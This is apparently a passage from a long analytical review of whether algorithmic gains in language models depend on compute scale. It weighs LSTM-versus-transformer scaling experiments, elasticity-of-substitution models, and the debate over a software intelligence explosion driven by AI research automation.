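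Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent gain, which comes from dividing a compute budget better between model size and data. Kaplan's group had recommended increasing model size as $C^{0.73}$ and data as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is compute. DeepMind's 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, increases both about equally. Gundlach's group did not train models to measure the difference, but used DeepMind's published loss formula to calculate that the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The real saving may have been smaller, because it is unclear how many developers had followed the old rule.

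For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they multiply three factors:

$$\underbrace{352}_{\text{LSTM to transformer}} \times \underbrace{3.7}_{\text{Chinchilla scaling}} \times \underbrace{2.6}_{\text{everything else}} \approx 3{,}360.$$

Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The result is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may provide a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than Moore's law provided over a decade.

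Because algorithmic gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. As compute budgets rise, the advantage of a modern mixture-of-experts transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. In the same calculation, its advantage over an ordinary dense transformer stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline is zero.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

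The largest of these runs used 1 to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token. The 2023 budget is roughly 100,000 times larger. To match a transformer trained on that budget, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 100 million times what the largest LSTM run used. Even the 29-fold figure seems to extrapolate the LSTM's curve somewhat beyond its data.

Small errors in the slopes therefore change the estimated gain greatly. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25%. If the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If A stays fixed instead, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, also gives a total of 6,930 instead of the earlier 3,360. The share due to scale-dependent changes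 is more stable, at close to 90% in the abstract and more than half in all the tests with altered slopes.

The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had a single layer, which did better than two layers at both the smallest and largest sizes tested, but two layers or more might work better in a network a thousand times larger. The largest LSTM was 384 units wide and had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its vocabulary table took up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million weights, leaving only about 1.2 million in the recurrent layer. In a much wider LSTM, most of the weights would be recurrent, and its loss might follow a different curve. Training also sent errors back through only 32 tokens at a time in the LSTM, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens in a sequence.

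Other evidence on slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the architecture or the optimiser barely affected the slope. They also cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, in which transformers got better at modelling speech faster with scale than LSTMs did.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that Gundlach's group may have understated scale dependence. It cites two studies in which the gain from mixtures of experts grew with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but both are well above the constant twofold gain that Gundlach's group assumed.

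*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the results as conclusive evidence against forecasting models in which algorithms and compute contribute independently. The experiments are too small to be conclusive. They are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, but they do not show how large that advantage had become by 2023.

### Tests at 50 and 110 million weights

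In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested several changes to a small GPT-2-style model at two sizes. The changes included multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values, and sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. The researchers trained every version for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each needed to reach the same loss.

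| Change | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues call the first two changes compute-dependent because they hurt the small model and had almost no effect on the larger one. They call the others compute-independent, but the combined gain from those fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. So these changes also depend on scale, but they help less in the larger model rather than more. If the decline continued, they would matter little in large models.

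Two model sizes are too few to tell. One result is also hard to reconcile with the method. At 110 million weights, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.418 compared with 3.542), so its gain should have been above 1.

Sanderson and colleagues use published training-compute figures to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer itself. This gives only limited support to the extrapolated 77-fold gain, because the upper end of the range compares a transformer with several convolutional models working together (an ensemble), not with an LSTM. The published figures also appear to reflect chip time rather than useful arithmetic, so they may exaggerate the gain per FLOP.

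### A recurrent network with a similar slope

Gundlach and colleagues left out recurrent designs invented after the transformer because they wanted to measure what the field had gained since 2012. That choice is reasonable for a history, but their result does not apply to recurrent networks in general.

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a version of xLSTM, a recent successor to the LSTM. Like Mamba-2, this version updates its state by simple scaling and addition, so its training can run in chunks on matrix units. They trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 transformers similar to Meta's Llama 2, with 80 million to 7 billion weights, using 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP per run. The largest run used several hundred thousand times as much compute as the largest in Gundlach's study.

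On sequences of 8,192 tokens, xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every budget. With 22 training tokens per weight, the exponent was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM, so the transformer improved slightly faster and the gap narrowed a little as budgets grew. These exponents are not comparable with those above, because Beck and colleagues did not subtract a minimum loss before fitting.

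Beck and colleagues found that the best xLSTM and transformer models for each compute budget had about the same loss when they were the same size. An xLSTM reaches a lower loss on a given budget because it uses less compute to relate tokens to one another, which leaves enough for a larger model. On a text of 8,192 tokens, the matrix products that relate tokens in attention add about 67% to the arithmetic of a transformer layer 1,024 numbers wide, but only 17% at a width of 4,096. This may be why the gap between the designs narrowed, and xLSTM's lead could become very small in much wider models unless their texts are also longer.

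The developers of xLSTM, including LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, ran the study. They measured only loss, not performance on tasks such as finding facts in a document, where Mamba-3 scored far below a transformer. They did not compare xLSTM with mixtures of experts or hybrids. Still, recurrence alone does not seem to explain why the old LSTM gained so little from extra compute.

### Gain per FLOP and gain per second

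Compute-equivalent gains count arithmetic, but a developer pays for chip time. To convert one into the other, multiply by the relative speed of the two programs:

$$\text{gain in chip time} = \text{gain per FLOP} \times \frac{\text{useful FLOP/s of the new method}}{\text{useful FLOP/s of the old method}}.$$

FlashAttention speeds up training without changing the result of attention. Its gain per FLOP should therefore be 1, and Sanderson and colleagues measured 1.06 and 1.00. But it cut their training time from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 for the larger one. A history of AI that counts only FLOP would leave out FlashAttention and most of the other kernel and networking work of the past decade.

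The reverse mistake is to count such work twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, and whose engineers then restore it to 60%. Their work makes training 1.5 times faster, but anyone who calculates the growth in compute from the number of chips, assuming constant utilisation, has already counted that gain.

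The same post tries to separate these effects for a model that matches GPT-2, whose training cost fell roughly 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in 2026. It suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for using the chips better and 8 for better data. These are guesses by a writer who claims no expertise in training language models, but they show how a single drop in cost can combine very different kinds of progress.

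Timings can also depend heavily on the software. Beck and colleagues report that, after a prompt of 16,000 tokens, their largest xLSTM generated each token faster than their smallest transformer. The roofline rule would predict the opposite if the largest model had billions of weights, because reading them would take longer than reading a small transformer's weights and cache. The transformer's software was probably inefficient in ways unrelated to these reads.

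The original transformer's gain over the LSTM from hardware speed can be roughly compared with its gain per FLOP. In the earlier V100 example, memory traffic limited an LSTM layer to about 36% of peak speed, so the transformer could be up to 2.8 times faster for the same arithmetic. Waiting between steps could slow the LSTM further. But the transformer's estimated gain per FLOP was 7.9 times at the small scale and 77 times at 2017 budgets. On these figures, the transformer would have outperformed the LSTM even on a chip that ran both equally well, so its fit with the hardware cannot be the only reason for its success.

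Hardware may still have influenced the result per FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues found little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers. If they did that work partly because transformers ran faster, some of the transformer's advantage per FLOP comes from the extra research. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough search for better LSTM settings at every size might narrow the gap.

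The transformer's advantage was visible at the smallest scale tested, but most of it appeared only with more compute. The base transformer of 2017 took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. A single K20X, Nvidia's data-centre chip of 2012, could have done that in ten days at its peak speed, or a few weeks in practice. A small laboratory could therefore have discovered a large advantage several years earlier if someone had thought of the design and of later aids such as layer normalisation (2016). Using the 2023 compute budget, at which the extrapolated advantage exceeds a thousandfold, would have taken the same chip more than a century.

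## Whether capability grows only as fast as the slower of algorithms and hardware

The experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest that some algorithms save more compute when a developer has more of it, so algorithms and hardware depend on each other to some extent. The claim that capability grows only as fast as the slower of the two is stronger. It implies that extra progress in one adds nothing to capability until the other catches up. Economists have formulas for this kind of question because the same problem arises when a factory hires workers without buying machines.

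### How strongly one input can limit the other

Many researchers assume that capability depends on effective compute, which is the compute used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Efficiency here means the factor by which the algorithms reduce the compute needed. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient in a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. It would still triple if training compute stayed the same. If capability instead depends on whichever is smaller, training compute or algorithmic efficiency, it stops growing when the smaller one does.

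A formula with a constant elasticity of substitution covers the cases in between. If both inputs have equal weight, it is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}T^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. In the table, A and T both start at 1, then one rises tenfold or without limit while the other stays at 1.

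| Elasticity | Output after a tenfold rise | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 (the smaller input decides) | 1 | 1 |

(At an elasticity of 1 the output is the square root of A × T, which ranks models in the same order as effective compute.)

Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, so the slower input eventually limits growth, though this can take many years. Suppose A grows tenfold a year and T threefold. At an elasticity of 0.5, output grows 4.6-fold in the first year and 3.2-fold in the third, almost as slowly as T. At 0.9, it grows 5.4-fold in the first year and still 3.8-fold in the eleventh.

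"Slower" is also imprecise, because if the smaller input limits output, that input may be the faster-growing one. Suppose T starts 100 times larger than A, with the same growth rates as before. A grows tenfold a year and needs almost four years to catch up. Until then, output also grows tenfold a year. After that, T is the smaller input, and output grows at T's slower rate.

### Algorithms that need compute to work

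In an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues contrast effective compute with an extreme case in which algorithmic gains depend on scale:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

If T is 10, increasing A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and increasing A further does nothing. If A is already 100 or more, increasing T from 10 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. Hardware is the limit in this second case, yet capability grows a hundredfold while hardware grows only tenfold.

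Forethought used the results of Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much scale matters. With compute budgets growing as they did, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Progress at fixed compute was therefore about half as fast, but it would have stopped if capability depended only on the smaller input and compute were the smaller one. However, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for almost all of the 155-fold gain, and without it the doubling time would be much longer. The 21,400-fold figure also relies on extrapolating far beyond the experiments.

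The implications for future progress are unclear. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might find improvements more slowly than past rates suggest, but larger budgets may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile. Forethought points out that if researchers stopped adding compute at 10³² FLOP, they might have many algorithms to discover that nobody could have noticed at 10²⁷. Cunningham and colleagues add that growing budgets may have led researchers to algorithms that favour large budgets. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount.

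### How fast each side is growing

Estimates of hardware growth depend on what people count. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 for the compute used to train notable models, and 3.3 times a year for the total computing power of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

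Estimates for algorithms disagree far more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at about 1.6-fold a year for a fixed model size and amount of data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests the gain might be 60-fold, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews several older estimates and guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. His guess includes gains from better data and from post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions or to reason.

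| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute for training notable models, since 2010 | 4–5× |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Algorithms, fixed model size and data (Gundlach) | 1.6× |
| Algorithms, language models of 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 3× |
| Algorithms, data and post-training (Ho's best guess) | 10× |
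| Algorithms, models of 2023–2025 (MIRI) | 16–60× |

Capability has no natural unit. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that tenfold more training compute goes with about 15 more points. If the gains from algorithms and compute simply multiply, 14 points a year means effective compute grows about 8.6-fold a year.

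How much of that came from algorithms depends on how much training compute grew. Algorithms contributed a factor of 1.9 if compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, and the whole 8.6 if it did not grow at all. Ho writes that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which fits his higher estimate. Outsiders cannot check this, because companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024. The 15 points may also be too many, because they come from comparing different models, and the larger ones were probably newer and had better algorithms too.

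### Why "slower" needs a common unit

Which side is slower depends on the figures chosen. Chip sales, at 2.5, grow more slowly than Ho's estimate of 10 for algorithms, but Gundlach's estimate is 1.6, which is lower than any of the hardware figures.

Hardware growth can mean growth in the number of chips, in their combined computing power, or in the compute used to train a model. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in one recent quarter than in the quarter before, while their combined computing power doubled because each chip was also faster. Training compute has grown faster than the total supply of chips, which cannot continue indefinitely because it requires developers to keep running each training job for longer or giving it a larger share of the world's chips.

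The compute-equivalent gain expresses better algorithms as a multiple of compute, but researchers usually calculate it by assuming that the contributions of algorithms and hardware multiply. They take a model's capability, estimate how much compute the old algorithms would have needed to reach it, and divide by the compute the developer actually used. In the example in which capability rises from 100 to 10,000, this method gives an algorithmic efficiency of 10 before the developer buys extra hardware and 100 afterwards, even though the algorithms haven't changed. Researchers who measure progress this way therefore cannot test whether algorithms could have advanced without the hardware.

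Growth rates also don't show whether algorithms or hardware is ahead. To find the scarcer input, researchers have to increase one while holding the other fixed, or find a case where this happened.

### GPT-5

Among leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, comes closest to a case of capability rising while training compute fell. Epoch AI thinks it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, but it was more capable. Training compute therefore does not always limit how fast capability grows. This is still compatible with the rule that the scarcer input limits capability, because that input could have been algorithms when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5.

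Much of the improvement probably came from training the model to reason before it answers. Ho cites an estimate that, on some mathematics and science tests, this reduced the compute needed for a given score about tenfold.

OpenAI may not have used less hardware overall. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and published figures for the smaller model usually leave out the compute used for the larger one. A final run could therefore use less compute while the experiments and larger models that made it successful used more.

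Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, which had come out a month earlier and had taken about five times as much training compute. The obvious explanation is that the two companies had different algorithms and data all along. Treating the difference as one month of progress would imply that the training compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

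### Researchers and the computers they experiment on

Progress in algorithms depends on hardware, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace research compute with researchers. Whether algorithms can replace hardware in a finished model is a separate question. The effects of algorithms and training compute on capability might multiply even if researchers could do nothing without experiments, but a hardware shortage would then also slow the search for better algorithms.

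Their method estimates the elasticity from how strongly companies respond to relative prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with computers will buy much more compute per employee. They collected 27 observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

The price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies used far more compute per employee. Treating research compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so compute and researchers are good substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so much that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share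 of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers could not replace it. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions reach opposite answers from the same data because they make different assumptions about what an experiment is. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, the first version is closer to the truth. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". That favours the second version, at least for some kinds of idea.

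Neither estimate is very secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company can run, and they concede that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The estimate cited above, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went on work other than final runs, would make the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three, though the two may count different things. A constant error in the ratio would not change the result, but a ratio that shifted over the years would. The first estimate also fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way. They describe this as similar to their main result, but the main result is above 1, and a value below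 1 would mean that a ceiling exists.

In Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, a researcher on Google's Gemini models guesses that ten times the compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster. If compute and researchers have equal weights, this implies that they are close to perfect substitutes. But the same guess also fits an elasticity of 1 if compute has a weight of 0.7. This single guess suggests that compute matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence about whether a ceiling exists.

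### The dispute over progress without new chips

The claim that capability grows only as fast as the slower of algorithms and hardware matters most for what some researchers call a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms at an accelerating rate without additional hardware.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a software explosion is unlikely. Of the software fields Epoch examined, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each increasing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. That suggests that experiments matter, though Epoch admits it cannot show that researchers are unable to replace them. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines at 0.7, and Epoch calculates that at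 this level an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Epoch also notes that programmers have automated much of their own work over the decades without causing an explosion.

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by working out the speed limit this argument implies. At an elasticity of about 0.7, an unlimited number of superhuman AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. Economists' estimates for other industries imply limits between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson finds a limit below ten times implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every program. Someone who believes in tight limits could disagree with that judgement.

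His objection to using factory data is more convincing. In those studies the ratio of workers to machines typically varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure how many workers there are, not how clever they are. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Elasticity estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, probably because companies reorganise their work around whatever they have plenty of.

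Davidson also argues that a fixed supply of compute does not fix the number of experiments, since doubling an algorithm's efficiency allows twice as many on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that the number of these has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This would be strong evidence if there were a reliable measure of algorithmic progress. But if algorithms save more compute at larger scales, bigger training runs would have kept the measured rate high even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas.

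The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Ho, who expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, gives about a 15% chance of software progress of that size.

Time may also limit progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists fixed compute and the months it can take to train each new model as the two main obstacles. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion leave out how well people can divide research into parallel tasks. If one experiment has to finish before anyone can plan the next, adding researchers or chips won't entirely remove the wait.

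### Whether AI progress already feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether better AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or training compute. Suppose a new model scores one point higher on Epoch's index and raises research effort by a fraction x. They assume that algorithmic efficiency then rises by about the same fraction, because research effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year. By their estimate, that efficiency gain adds 6.5x points to the index. Each round of improvement is therefore larger than the last if 6.5x is more than 1, which requires x to be above about 15%.

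To estimate the actual value, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said its Claude models made them four times as productive. The company's best model had gained 16 points since February 2025, when such tools had no clear effect. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is too high but that the benefit per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

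The comparison depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. With Ho's figure of tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. With Gundlach's figure of 1.6-fold, the threshold rises to about 36%. But the engineers' gain applies only to the part of research that people do. If salaries are about a third of the total cost, as one estimate for training AI models suggests, making people four times as productive raises research effort by only about 3% per point. On balance, the calculation suggests that progress was not yet feeding itself, though the margin is uncertain.

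A direct test supports this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave AI agents money to spend on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars, further spending achieved almost nothing. Returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. The money also paid for GPU time, so the agents seem to have run out of ideas rather than compute.

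Progress could also reinforce itself through sales. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make better models possible. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through research. It still makes hardware growth depend partly on algorithms, so the two do not grow independently at fixed rates.

### Chips, memory and electricity

The rule that the scarcest input limits output fits hardware supply better than AI as a whole. A chipmaker cannot sell a finished AI processor without its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so extra processors do not help when memory is scarce. A data centre also cannot run the processors without electricity.

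Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that compute, investment and energy supply can all keep growing at their recent exponential rates until 2030. It counts chip or energy shortages, a loss of investor confidence and tight regulation among the most credible reasons they might not. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

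The largest data centres may also stop growing for a while. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a set of short posts, includes a forecast that no data centre will have much more capacity than the largest current one, Colossus 2, until the second half of 2027. Total computing power can still grow as companies build more sites of similar size.

Algorithms can make up for some shortages but not others. DeepSeek's compressed cache, for example, saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. No algorithm can replace a missing power supply, but a more efficient algorithm gets more out of the available power.

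### Experiments that would tell the models apart

The most direct test would be for AI companies to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare what the teams achieve, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge this would be expensive. AI agents could stand in for some of the people, or a company could ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

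Doubling one input is probably too small a change to reveal the elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, it multiplies output by 1.41 if the elasticity is 1 and by 1.33 if it is 0.5, a difference too small for a manager's guess to detect. A tenfold increase multiplies output by 3.2 and 1.8 respectively, and a hundredfold increase by 10 and just under 2. A company could test the hundredfold case with agents, because it can multiply their number that much for a week, which it cannot do with people. It would have to limit the compute for experiments separately from the compute that runs the agents.

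A different experiment would test how algorithms and hardware combine in a finished model. Researchers could train old and new designs at many compute budgets, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but extend the range much higher. If algorithms and compute multiply, the new design saves the same factor of compute at every budget. If gains depend on scale, that factor grows with the budget. If the smaller input limits performance, a better algorithm makes no difference below some budget. A run of 10²² FLOP would take about 300 H100s one day at 40% utilisation, and somewhat longer for a design that uses the chip less efficiently. That is at least 10,000 times the compute of the largest run in the earlier study, but any large AI company could easily afford it.

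If companies published how much compute they used for each model since 2024 and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, outsiders could check whether algorithms have recently improved twofold or tenfold a year. They could also see whether, and how soon, progress slows at companies that have trouble getting chips.
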